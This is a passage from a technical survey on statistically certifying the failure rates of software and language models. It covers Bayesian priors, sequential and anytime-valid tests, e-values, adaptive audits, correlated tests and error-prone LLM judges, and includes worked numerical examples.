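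### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Developers often want to count tests of an old version as evidence about a new one. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a second belief, a confidence φ that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. If φ is 1, every clean test of the old version counts as a test of the new one, but a φ even slightly below 1 considerably reduces how much those tests count.

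Suppose that θ for the old version and φ are both 0.9, and the old version has passed 830 tests. By their formula, the new version needs about 1,450 clean tests to reach 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.001. If the old version had passed 10,000 tests, the new one would need about 2,070. A longer clean record for the old version makes the claim harder to support because the worst prior includes a 10% chance that the old version is almost perfect and the new one is worse than the threshold. That possibility becomes more probable the longer the old version runs without failure.

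Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use a similar method for a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving. They state a θ of 0.8 for each season separately and a φ of 0.9, with the same ε and b as above. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off with more winter driving.

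### After a failure

A single failure can destroy most of the confidence that conservative Bayesian inference provides. Suppose θ is 0.9 and one of the 520 tests fails. A failure is least probable at the lowest rates, so the worst prior now places the probability θ at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, instead of at ε. If that rate is one in a million, confidence that the true rate is below 0.001 falls from 90% before the tests to about 1.3% after them. Reaching 95% would take about 7,660 tests in total with no further failures, compared with 830 if none had failed. A classical plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 tests.

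If the assessor sets no lowest possible failure rate, the confidence falls to zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025) examine such cases in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into intervals and gives a probability for each one. The paper then provides a general solution for the worst-case probability, among all priors that fit, that the software will handle its next m demands without failure.

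With only two intervals, one observed failure makes the worst-case probability zero, however many successes accompany it. The worst prior puts the lower interval's probability at a failure rate of exactly zero, which the observed failure rules out, and the rest at a rate close to 1, where the next demands would almost certainly fail. Salako and Muhammad defend this result, though it may seem absurdly strict for software that has worked thousands of times. The assessor has stated too little to exclude that prior, so the method can't justify a higher probability.

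A third interval can make the answer positive, but sometimes still too low. One of their examples requires a 99% probability that the next 46 demands succeed. If the middle interval extends above about 0.0002, no amount of failure-free operation after a failure can meet that requirement.

They also consider what to do when a developer fixes the fault that caused a failure. An earlier study by Littlewood and Wright showed that it is more conservative to keep all the results, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing than to discard the earlier results and restart the count. The table gives the total number of demands needed for the 99% requirement under that rule.

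| Failures so far | Uniform prior | Conservative priors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The conservative totals are about ten times higher with no failures, and between five and six times higher with one or two failures. They are this high partly because Salako and Muhammad took the interval probabilities from the uniform prior, which gives a 99.99% chance that the failure rate is above 0.0001. An assessor with good evidence for a lower rate would need fewer demands.

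Even the assumption that a fix changes nothing may be too optimistic. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse the fault can make the system. Developers who retrain a language model to stop one kind of harmful answer face the same risk, because retraining can change its answers to other requests.

### Ranges of priors for language models

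An assessor can update a set of plausible priors and report the range of results, instead of searching for the worst prior. For example, an assessor who can't choose between the uniform and Jeffreys priors could report that the 520 clean tests give between 41% and 69% confidence in a failure rate below 0.001. Statisticians call this approach imprecise probability.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies imprecise probability to language models. It groups tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into narrower types of task. Each type has its own success rate with a beta prior. The types within a domain share an expected success rate and a measure of how closely they cluster around it, so results on one type inform the estimates for the others.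 The assessor gives ranges for the numbers that define these priors. For example, an expert might expect a success rate between 80% and 90%, and give that belief the weight of 30 to 100 observations.

The method then averages the success rates, weighting each by how often users bring that type of task. The mix of tasks made a large difference to the result for one of the four models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on another. Its expected failure rate is about 13% if the first test represents 90% of use and about 41% if the second does. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same change in use raises the expected failure rate only from about 11% to 15%.

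The range of priors mattered much less. In a simulation with 1,900 tests and a known mix of tasks, the median estimates of the overall success rate ran from 57.4% to 58.2%, close to the true value of 58.6%. The results for larger samples are harder to interpret, because some of the published medians lie outside their 90% intervals. Failures were common in all these experiments, so the data could outweigh the priors. For failures as rare as one in a thousand, the range of estimates would be much wider unless the assessor ran far more tests. The method also covers only priors of a particular mathematical form, so its lowest estimate of the success rate can be more optimistic than the worst case in conservative Bayesian inference.

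### A separate failure rate for each prompt

A model can have a low average failure rate and still fail almost every time on a particular prompt. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore run each prompt many times and model its success rate with a separate beta distribution. From these distributions they can calculate the average success rate, the number of prompts above a chosen rate, or the rate for the worst prompt.

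One of their tests gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of attempts to make models misbehave. The model refused most of the requests more than 95% of the time. But there was a 0.9 probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time. Anyone who repeated that request would get a harmful answer on almost every attempt. A single run could have shown that the request sometimes succeeds, but not how often.

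The method can also choose which prompt to run next, favouring those expected to reduce uncertainty most. When the aim was to count prompts above a chosen success rate, this saved more than 40% of the runs on three of the four benchmarks. It saved almost none on JailbreakBench when the required refusal rate was 95%, because most prompts needed many runs to confirm that they were above that rate. When the required rate was 80% or lower, it saved 54% to 84% of the runs.

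Treating every prompt separately makes the choice of prior more important. Suppose an auditor runs 100 prompts 50 times each and sees no failures. With a separate uniform prior for each prompt, the expected average failure rate is 1 in 52, or 1.9%. With one uniform prior for a common failure rate, the same 5,000 clean results give about 0.02%. The separate priors also imply that the worst prompt probably fails around 9% of the time. The JailbreakBench finding does not come from such priors, because a refusal rate near zero requires a prompt that the model actually answered repeatedly. But for a system that rarely fails, separate priors can make the average failure rate look far higher than the evidence suggests. Kher and colleagues propose linking the prompts in future work, so that clean results on some would lower the estimated failure rates of the others.

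## Audits that adapt and stop as they go

Kher and colleagues' method uses the results so far to choose the next prompt. Many auditors work similarly, and also decide when to stop as they go. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that guides for AI developers often recommend a test suite of only 10 to 50 cases. Adaptive testing makes good use of a small number of tests, but it breaks the guarantees behind ordinary p-values and confidence bounds, which assume that the auditor fixed the number of tests and the sampling method beforehand.

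### Testing until the result looks good

Suppose a system's failure rate is exactly 0.001, and a tester wants to show at 95% confidence that it is lower. The system passes if it completes 2,995 tests without a failure. If it fails once, the tester extends the test to about 4,740 runs and allows one failure. If it fails again, the tester extends the test to about 6,290 runs and allows two. Each plan on its own would pass this system 5% of the time, but a tester who tries all three in turn passes it 9.4% of the time. If the tester can keep extending the test without limit, the system is certain to pass eventually. A tester who instead restarts the count after every failure would need about 19,000 runs on average to get 2,995 in a row without a failure.

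Statisticians have warned about this since the 1940s, and Francis Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) reviews the history and cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

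A plan to collect more data can invalidate a p-value even if nobody carries it out. In an example from Chugg and colleagues, a trial of 50 patients gives a p-value of 0.1, and the researchers' boss, hearing only that the result is promising, agrees to pay for 30 more patients. If the extension goes ahead, the standard ways of combining the two batches don't give a valid p-value. If the boss instead hears the actual figure and cancels the extension, the original p-value is still invalid, because a different result from the first 50 patients would have led to a trial of 80.

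Some methods for testing language models stop early by design. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) proposes running each prompt repeatedly until the estimated failure rate settles, which usually took 20 to 50 runs. This rule can miss rare failures, because a prompt with a failure rate of 0.001 has a 95% chance of producing no failures in 50 runs, and its estimated rate would then stay at zero and appear settled. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that guards against this by multiplying its uncertainty by five when a model succeeds on fewer than 1% of attempts. The adjustment delays stopping but does not by itself limit how often a tester reaches the wrong verdict.

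Choosing cases adaptively can also bias the measured failure rate. If an auditor sees two early failures in chemistry and switches to chemistry questions, the share of failures will probably exceed the average failure rate in real use. A developer who steers away from topics with failures will probably underestimate that rate. Zhou and colleagues conclude that arbitrary sampling cannot test average performance, so an adaptive audit needs to test a different hypothesis.

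### Wald's sequential test

The sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945) set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, lets a tester stop early while still controlling the error rates. The tester chooses two exact failure rates and updates their likelihood ratio after every observation. The tester accepts one rate if the ratio reaches an upper limit, accepts the other if it falls to a lower limit, and otherwise continues.

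A tester might compare failure rates of 0.0005 and 0.001, with the ratio measuring support for the lower one. Each clean test multiplies the ratio by 0.9995/0.999, or about 1.0005, and each failure halves it. If the tester certifies the system when the ratio reaches 16 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/4, a system with no failures passes after 5,542 tests. Each failure adds about 1,385 tests to that number, and three failures in the first 1,385 tests are enough for rejection.

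With these limits, a system with a failure rate of 0.0005 passes 81% of the time and one with a rate of 0.001 passes 5%. The test takes about 12,700 trials on average for the better system and 7,200 for the worse one, while the fixed plan with almost the same error rates takes 19,440 for either. The better system therefore needs about a third fewer trials, close to the 40% reduction that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report for their sequential capability tests. In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, at either failure rate, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average.

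Published savings from sequential tests can look larger than they are. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tests whether an AI agent succeeds in at least 95% of sessions or at most 85%. It reports that the sequential test needs about 58 sessions, compared with 184 for a fixed sample. The 184 comes from a general formula for estimating any rate to within ten percentage points. A fixed sample designed to distinguish 85% from 95%, with a 5% risk of each error, needs about 90 sessions.

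Wald's error rates hold only if the tester keeps to the two rates and the stopping rule. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* points out that the error rates do not hold for a team that watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) adds that they do not cover hypotheses that change with the data. The tester in that paper samples answers from a language model until it is clear which is the most common, and the leading answer can change along the way. The paper proposes keeping a separate running score, called an e-process, for each answer.

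### A bet against the threshold

An e-process is easiest to understand as the money of someone who bets against a null hypothesis. Here the null is "the failure rate is 0.001 or higher", and the bettor starts with $1. Before each test, the bettor names a rate r below 0.001 and stakes all the money on it. A clean test multiplies the money by (1 − r)/0.999, and a failure multiplies it by r/0.001. If the true rate is exactly 0.001, the expected multiplier is

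0.999 × (1 − r)/0.999 + 0.001 × r/0.001 = 1,

so the bet is fair. At any higher rate, failures are more common and the bettor expects to lose money. The bettor therefore can't expect a profit under any rate in the null, and a large fortune is evidence against all of those rates at once.

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every rate in the null, which makes the corresponding game fair under all of those rates. For some null hypotheses, no single game that is fair under every possibility is worth playing. Ramdas and colleagues describe a solution in which the bettor plays many games at once, each against a different part of the null, and counts only the money in the game with the least.

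Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the null is true, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. So the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. This is because a fair game has an expected payout of at most $1 under any quitting rule, so a bettor who quits on reaching $20 can't get there more than one time in twenty on average. Savage's bound gave the same limit for two exact rates and one planned test, and Ville's inequality extends it to every moment at which a tester might stop. It therefore suits the continuous auditing of deployed systems that Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) call for in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, which has no natural end.

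If the bettor names a failure rate of zero, the auditor's 520 clean tests turn $1 into $1.68. The bettor would reach $20 after 2,995 clean tests, the same number as in the classical plan, but a single failure would lose all the money. If the bettor names a higher rate, the money grows more slowly with each clean test, but a failure doesn't wipe it out.

| Rate the bettor names | Clean tests to reach $20 | Effect of one failure | Average tests to reach $20 if the named rate is correct |
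|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | Loses everything | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 3,327 | Leaves a tenth | 4,470 |
| 0.0005 | 5,987 | Leaves half | 19,510 |
| 0.0009 | 29,929 | Leaves nine-tenths | 578,000 |

A bettor who names 0.0005 has only $1.30 after 520 clean tests, but can recover from a failure with about 1,385 more clean tests. The multipliers are the same as in Wald's test. Any likelihood ratio with the null rate in the denominator is a bet of this kind, and naming the true rate makes the money grow fastest in the long run.

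Nobody knows the true rate in advance, so the bettor may want to hedge. A bettor who puts 50 cents on a rate of zero and 50 cents on 0.0005 has $20 after 3,530 clean tests, and a failure wipes out only the half bet on zero. The bettor can also change the named rate as results come in, provided they choose each rate before the test it applies to.

A method can allow stopping at any time and still require far too many tests. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) bounds an error rate with confidence limits that hold at every sample size simultaneously. These limits are valid for any error rate but loose when failures are rare. After 520 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit is 7.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3.4 million such tests.

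### How to read an e-value

A large e-value is evidence against the null, but a small one need not be evidence for it, because the bettor may have bet badly. Suppose one of 3,000 tests fails. A bettor who bet on a failure rate of zero has lost everything, so the e-value against "0.001 or higher" is 0. Yet the best-fit ratio favours a rate below 0.001 by 2.5 to 1. Chugg and colleagues mention the extreme case of a bettor who never risks any money and ends with $1 whatever the data show.

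They argue that a small e-value can support the null only if its reciprocal is a valid e-value when the two hypotheses are swapped, and the alternative is a serious hypothesis about the world. A likelihood ratio between two plausible failure rates meets both conditions.

A large e-value does not always support a particular alternative. If the program zip can shorten a string of supposedly random bits by ten bits, the e-value against randomness is 2^10, or 1,024. That is strong evidence that the bits are not random, but it gives little reason to think they came from the odd probability distribution implied by zip's code.

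Chugg and colleagues compare e-values with other measures of evidence on 21 criteria drawn from rival schools of statistics. They warn against treating the list as a scorecard, since the schools disagree about which criteria matter. The table covers the criteria most relevant to an audit. Its Bayes factors use priors that express the analyst's own beliefs.

| Property | p-value | Likelihood ratio, two exact rates | Best-fit ratio | Bayes factor | e-value |
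|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits how often evidence misleads | Yes | Yes | Only with further calculation | No | Yes |
| Handles a range of rates | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Needs no rival hypothesis | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Leaves no choices to the analyst | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Allows new studies prompted by earlier results | No | Yes | No | Yes, without error limits | Yes |
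| Allows stopping a study at any time | No | Yes | No | Yes, without error limits | Only as an e-process |

The last row reflects the fact that an auditor can calculate a valid e-value for each possible sample size and still not have an e-process, because stopping at whichever value is largest would break the guarantee. Multiplying e-values avoids this if each one is fair given everything that came before it. Auditors can therefore combine e-values from separate audits by multiplying them, which doesn't generally work for best-fit ratios. If one audit has 520 clean tests and a second has one failure in 520, betting on a failure rate of 0.0005 gives 1.30 × 0.65, or 0.84, the same as for the pooled results.

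The main weakness of e-values is that analysts who place different bets can get different e-values from the same data. P-values and Bayes factors also depend on the analyst's choices, but statisticians agree more widely on what makes a good p-value (high power) than on what makes a good e-value.

E-values are also usually more conservative than p-values. A system with twelve failures passes the fixed plan of 19,440 tests, but that result gives an e-value of only about 4 for a bet on 0.0005. A system whose true rate is 0.0005 passes the fixed plan 80% of the time. Its e-process reaches 20 within the same number of tests only 64% of the time, and the auditor would have to allow about 26,800 tests to reach 80%. But half of such systems pass within about 15,700 tests, and the auditor can keep testing the others without invalidating the result.

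### Choosing the error level after seeing the data

In the classical theory, a test's error guarantee covers only the level chosen beforehand. A tester who planned for a 5% error level and got a p-value of 0.1% therefore can't claim a 0.1% level instead. Grünwald (2024) shows in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* what can go wrong when decisions depend on how small the p-value is.

In his example, health officials can vaccinate everyone over 60, everyone over 40, or the whole population. If the vaccine doesn't work, these choices cause losses of 20, 100 and 500 units, and the officials want an expected loss of at most 1 unit in that case. A natural rule is to pick the largest programme for which the p-value times the loss is at most 1. With a useless vaccine, the p-value falls between 0.01 and 0.05 in 4% of trials, between 0.002 and 0.01 in 0.8%, and below 0.002 in 0.2%. The expected loss is then

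0.04 × 20 + 0.008 × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6 units,

well over the limit. If the officials see only one programme, and the choice of programme depends on how strong the data look, the expected loss can rise to 3 units. With more options it can grow without limit.

Under the e-value version of the rule, the officials pick the largest programme whose loss is no greater than the e-value. If the vaccine is useless, the e-value is at most 1 on average, so the expected loss is at most 1 unit. This holds even if the officials think of the programmes only after seeing the results, as long as they chose the e-value's formula beforehand.

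A regulator could use the same rule to decide how widely to release an AI system. Suppose releasing an unsafe system would cause 20 units of harm in a small trial, 100 in one region and 500 worldwide. A developer betting on a failure rate of 0.0005 would need 5,987 clean tests for the trial, 9,204 for the regional release and 12,420 for the worldwide one. The regulator wouldn't have to list these options before testing began. The guarantee limits expected harm, but it doesn't mean that a developer who ends with an e-value of 1,000 had a 0.1% false certification rate all along.

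This flexibility also makes estimates less precise. In Grünwald's example of estimating an average, the 95% interval based on e-values is about 1.4 times as wide as the standard one. Making it as narrow would take nearly twice as many observations.

### An audit with two null hypotheses

Zhou and colleagues apply betting to audits in which the auditor freely chooses what to test. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of all inputs and on which the system's average score is below a target. Their experiments use a minimum share of 5%, and most use a target of 85% correct answers.

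The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. The auditor can bet against any sufficiently large group at any time and draw a random case from it. If the null is true, every such bet is fair or unfavorable to the auditor, however the auditor chooses the groups, so Ville's inequality holds. Rejecting this null means the system has a failure mode. It doesn't measure the average failure rate, and the auditor may not know exactly which group is responsible.

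Failing to reject the model's null wouldn't show that the system is sound, so Zhou and colleagues add the auditor's null. Under this null, the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m observations and then keep sampling from failing groups. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit.

They prove that before observation m, no valid test of the auditor's null has more power than its own error rate, because an auditor who has found nothing so far might still find something before the budget runs out. Betting against the auditor's null therefore starts only at observation m. Both games then run together, and the audit ends when either fortune reaches $20. The two nulls can't both be true, so the overall error rate stays at 5% without a correction for running two tests.

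The simplest bet against the model's null names a fixed accuracy below the target. If the target is 85% and the auditor names 65%, a wrong answer multiplies the money by 2.33 and a right answer by 0.76, so four wrong answers in a row end the audit. A bet against the auditor's null names an accuracy above the target. If the auditor names 95%, a system can pass after 27 right answers in a row at the earliest, counting from the start of that game.

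The auditor can refine the bet against the model's null by adjusting the named accuracy based on earlier answers and by spreading the initial money over many possible starting times. Spreading the money helps because an auditor often needs practice before finding a weak group, and would otherwise lose most of the money while learning.

The main experiment used the 448 questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with simulated right and wrong answers. In the three faulty systems, accuracy in chemistry was 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77%, depending on the level of the question, while biology and physics stayed at 85% or above. A fourth system had no failure mode. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, with m set at 40. Zhou and colleagues repeated every condition 100 times. Some auditors chose from the existing questions, and others chose from questions written by a language model.

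The adaptive auditor trained small neural networks to predict which questions the system would get wrong, and retrained them after every answer. It found failure modes much more often than auditors that fixed their sampling plan in advance. It did best when it used both refinements to the bet. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could reject a faulty system after as few as 15 to 25 questions.

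No method reported a failure mode in the sound system in 100 audits, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on each method's false alarm rate is about 3%, consistent with the 5% limit. The sound system usually passed, but the adaptive auditor needed many more questions to pass it than the weaker auditors did, because it kept choosing the hardest ones. Setting m at 10 or 70 made little difference.

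The weaker auditors also often passed the faulty systems. These passes were statistically correct, since the systems had passed those particular audits, but Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could mistake them for proof of robustness.

They also audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and drug use, from hospital notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category, and 11 categories fell below the target of 83%. Over 40 repetitions of up to 400 comparisons each, the adaptive auditor with both refinements again outperformed every auditor except one that knew the weak categories beforehand. The adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories most, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and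 how often the auditor chose it.

A final experiment simulated an image classifier's accuracy on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with accuracy lowest on 18 black species. It produced similar results over 40 repetitions of up to 250 images each.

### Would the auditor have found the failure?

Passing an audit shows that a system is robust only if the auditor would have found any failure mode that existed. Zhou and colleagues call a strategy asymptotically consistent if, whenever a failure mode exists, the auditor eventually settles on groups that score below the target. They prove that with such a strategy, exactly one of the two nulls is true as the budget m grows without limit. Rejecting the auditor's null then certifies that the system has no failure mode.

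Several strategies meet this condition in theory. The auditor can sample at random and train a model to predict the system's score on each input, or use machine-learning algorithms that balance exploring new inputs against returning to inputs where the system looks weak.

But "eventually" may mean far more draws than any real audit can make, and the theorem gives no guarantee for an audit of, say, 40. If a failure mode makes up 5% of inputs, 40 random draws contain two cases of it on average and miss it entirely 13% of the time. Two cases are rarely enough to learn what the failures have in common. Researchers can test an auditor by planting a failure mode in a similar system and measuring how often the auditor finds it, much like Kaur's positive controls, though a planted failure may be easier to find than a natural one.

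The definition of a failure mode is also demanding, because a group can be any collection of inputs, including all the inputs on which the system fails. Suppose a system always gives the same answer to the same input and fails on 1% of inputs. Those inputs and another 4% of the total form a group of the minimum size with an accuracy of 80%, which is below the target. A system with fixed answers has no failure mode exactly when its average failure rate is at most 0.75%. No auditor could identify the group in this example without already knowing which answers were wrong, so consistency is hardest to achieve when failures follow no recognisable pattern.

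When an auditor writes new test questions, the verdict applies to the mix of questions the auditor produces. That mix may include failure modes that are rarer than 5% in real use and miss weaknesses that do occur there. Zhou and colleagues tested only automated auditors and left human experts and mixed teams to future work.

The method needs far fewer tests to find common failures than to rule out rare ones. Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most 0.001 in every sizeable group. An auditor who bets that some group fails 1% of the time multiplies the money by ten with each failure, so two failures close together are enough to reject the system. To pass the system, the auditor has to bet against a failure rate above 0.001, as in the example of the 520 tests. Even with the largest possible bet, that takes 2,995 tests without a failure after the search budget has run out.

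## When tests are correlated, judges err or conditions differ

The calculations so far assume that trials are independent, that the scorer recognises every failure, that the test inputs resemble real use, and that the system behaves the same in tests as elsewhere. Real audits often break at least one of these assumptions. A clean result then supports only a higher bound on the failure rate than the formulas give, and sometimes no bound.

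### Prompts that fail together

Benchmark authors often write prompts by varying a small number of templates, so a system that handles one version will probably handle the others too. Kaur corrects for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. If ρ is 0, prompts from the same family are no more alike than any others. If ρ is 1, they all pass or all fail together. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would carry as much information. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal count. The auditor's 520 clean tests would count as about 153, and the 95% upper bound would rise from 0.57% to 1.9%.

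This is only an approximation, because the design effect measures how much correlation increases the variance of an average, not how much it weakens the evidence from a clean result. Kaur therefore recommends a beta-binomial model for the final bound. It gives each family its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and uses that distribution to calculate the probability of the result. For the same 520 clean tests, the upper bound is 1.2%. A system with a failure rate exactly at the developer's threshold of 0.001 would pass all 520 tests 77% of the time, compared with 59% if the tests were independent.

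Under this model, adding prompts from new families lowers the bound more than adding prompts to existing ones. Doubling the number of clean tests to 1,040 lowers the bound to 0.58% if the extra prompts come from new families, but only to 0.83% if they come from existing ones. To support a rate below 0.001, the auditor needs about 6,075 clean tests in 243 families, compared with 2,995 if the tests were independent.

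The auditor can't estimate ρ from a clean result, because it has no failures to check for clustering, so they have to estimate ρ from other tests or assume a cautious value. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the bound from 1.2% to 2.3%.

The betting methods that allow early stopping don't solve this problem. They require that, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance of failure on each new test, given all the results so far, stays at or above the threshold. After the system passes several versions of one template, its chance of failing the next version can fall below the threshold even if its average failure rate is too high.

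### Doubts about independence

An auditor who is unsure whether the tests are independent can include that doubt in the prior. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extend conservative Bayesian inference in this way. Their model has two unknowns: the failure rate x, and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is higher, failures cluster, and so do successes. The probability of n clean tests is

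(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1).

A system with a failure rate of 0.001 has a 77% chance of passing all 520 tests if λ is 0.5, and a 95% chance if λ is 0.9. If λ is 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so the system has a 99.9% chance of passing them all, however many the auditor runs.

When an auditor doubts even slightly that tests are independent, more clean tests can eventually reduce confidence. The auditor in the earlier example was 90% confident that the failure rate was at most 0.0001, and needed 830 clean tests to be 95% confident that it was below 0.001. If this auditor also allows a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the worst-case confidence by Salako and Zhao's method peaks at about 93% after some 2,200 clean tests. It then falls to 87% after 10,000 tests and 11% after 50,000.

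This happens because the worst prior includes the possibility that the failure rate is just above 0.001 and all the tests share a single outcome, which clean results barely make less likely. If the tests were independent and the failure rate were 0.0001, 50,000 tests without a failure would be very unlikely, so clean results favor the pessimistic explanation.

Even a small chance that tests are correlated can greatly raise the bound on the failure rate. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), considers 100,000 failure-free tests of a system whose failure rate may be close to zero but can't be zero. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.000047. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance of positive correlation, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times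 as high.

Confidence does not collapse if the system might have no faults, because the absence of faults would also explain any number of clean tests. In one example, an assessor is 70% sure that a simple nuclear safety system has no faults. With a 5% chance of positive correlation between tests, confidence would level off at about 93%. This is little help with a language model, which is too complex for anyone to assume that it has no faults.

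A few failures can allow confidence to eventually approach certainty, because they show that the tests don't all share one outcome, although this takes many more successful tests. But if the assessor began with too strong a belief in positive correlation, the worst-case confidence stays at zero after isolated failures.

The worst case of perfectly correlated tests may be realistic, because Salako and Zhao point to two ordinary faults that would have the same effect: a procedure that generates only easy tests, and a scorer that misses failures. More tests of the same kind would not expose either fault, but running the same tests on a system known to fail could expose both.

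### Several answers to one prompt

Correlation also arises when a tester samples several answers to the same prompt. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic language model. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave an answer that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't report in the card how many were harmful. If each of the four prompts had between one and five harmful answers, the failure rate per answer was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Anthropic did report that one of the four prompts caused problems in about half its answers, so answers to the same prompt were clearly correlated. Kaur points out that users receive answers, so the rate per answer is more relevant to a claim about deployment than the rate per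 prompt.

Collecting more answers per prompt can reveal failures that a few answers would miss. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, four language models answered 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, first three times per prompt and then 100 times. With three answers per prompt, the models' average safety scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. With 100 answers, every model failed at least once on more prompts, because each prompt had more chances to produce a failure.

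Collecting 100 answers to each of the 90 prompts gave 9,000 results per model, but these are not independent tests of the model's average failure rate. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 50.5 and the effective sample size is only about 178. The repeats measure how often each of the 90 prompts leads to a failure, but they provide little information about other prompts. Shared server conditions may also make answers correlated, and intervals that assume independence would then be too narrow.

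### Judges that make mistakes

The same experiment shows how much a failure rate depends on the definition of failure. The table compares two of the models, each with 9,000 answers.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also answers that should have been refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent answers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

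Even with a clear definition, the scorer can be wrong. Language models now score many tests because human labelling is slow and expensive. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test that allows for such a judge's mistakes. They describe the judge by its true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the judge flags a share

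FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

of all answers. The auditor can therefore convert a limit on the failure rate into a limit on the flagged share. Suppose the failure rate must be below 25%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. It will flag 30% of the answers from a system exactly at the limit.

The auditor doesn't know the TPR and FPR exactly, so the method estimates them from a small calibration set that people have labelled. To certify the system, the flagged share must be below its limit by a safety margin of

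1.645 × √[s(1 − s)/N + t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀].

Here t is the limit on the failure rate, s is the corresponding flagged share, and N is the number of answers the judge scores. The calibration set contains n₁ failures and n₀ acceptable answers. The first term under the root covers chance variation in the judge's results, and the other two cover uncertainty about the judge. The factor of 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of false certification.

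One of Feng and colleagues' settings has a 25% limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. The table applies the formula to this setting, assuming 25 of the 100 human-labelled answers are failures.

| Method | Estimated failure rate needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | Below 17.9% |
| Judge with TPR 0.9 and FPR 0.1 | Below 18.8% |
| Judge with TPR 0.8 and FPR 0.2 | Below 14.0% |
| Judge with TPR 0.9 and FPR 0.1, both known exactly | Below 24.1% |

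A good system passes slightly more easily with the better judge than with human labels alone, but less easily with the worse judge, even though that judge adds 10,000 labels. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which a judge helps, and report that experiments with online comments, hate speech and chatbot safety agree with their theory. They also find a large gap between methods that estimate the judge's error rates and an ideal test that uses the true rates. More judge labels would not close this gap, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels.

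They compare their test with prediction-powered inference, which combines human and judge labels without modelling the judge's errors separately. Prediction-powered inference was more likely to certify good systems in their comparisons, but their own method shows which kind of error makes a judge unsuitable.

Feng and colleagues say their test keeps the risk of false certification within the chosen limit even with a finite calibration set. But the safety margin uses a normal approximation, which is unreliable when the set contains few failures. If it contains none, the auditor can't estimate the TPR. At a failure rate of 0.001, a random set of 100 answers contains no failures about 90% of the time.

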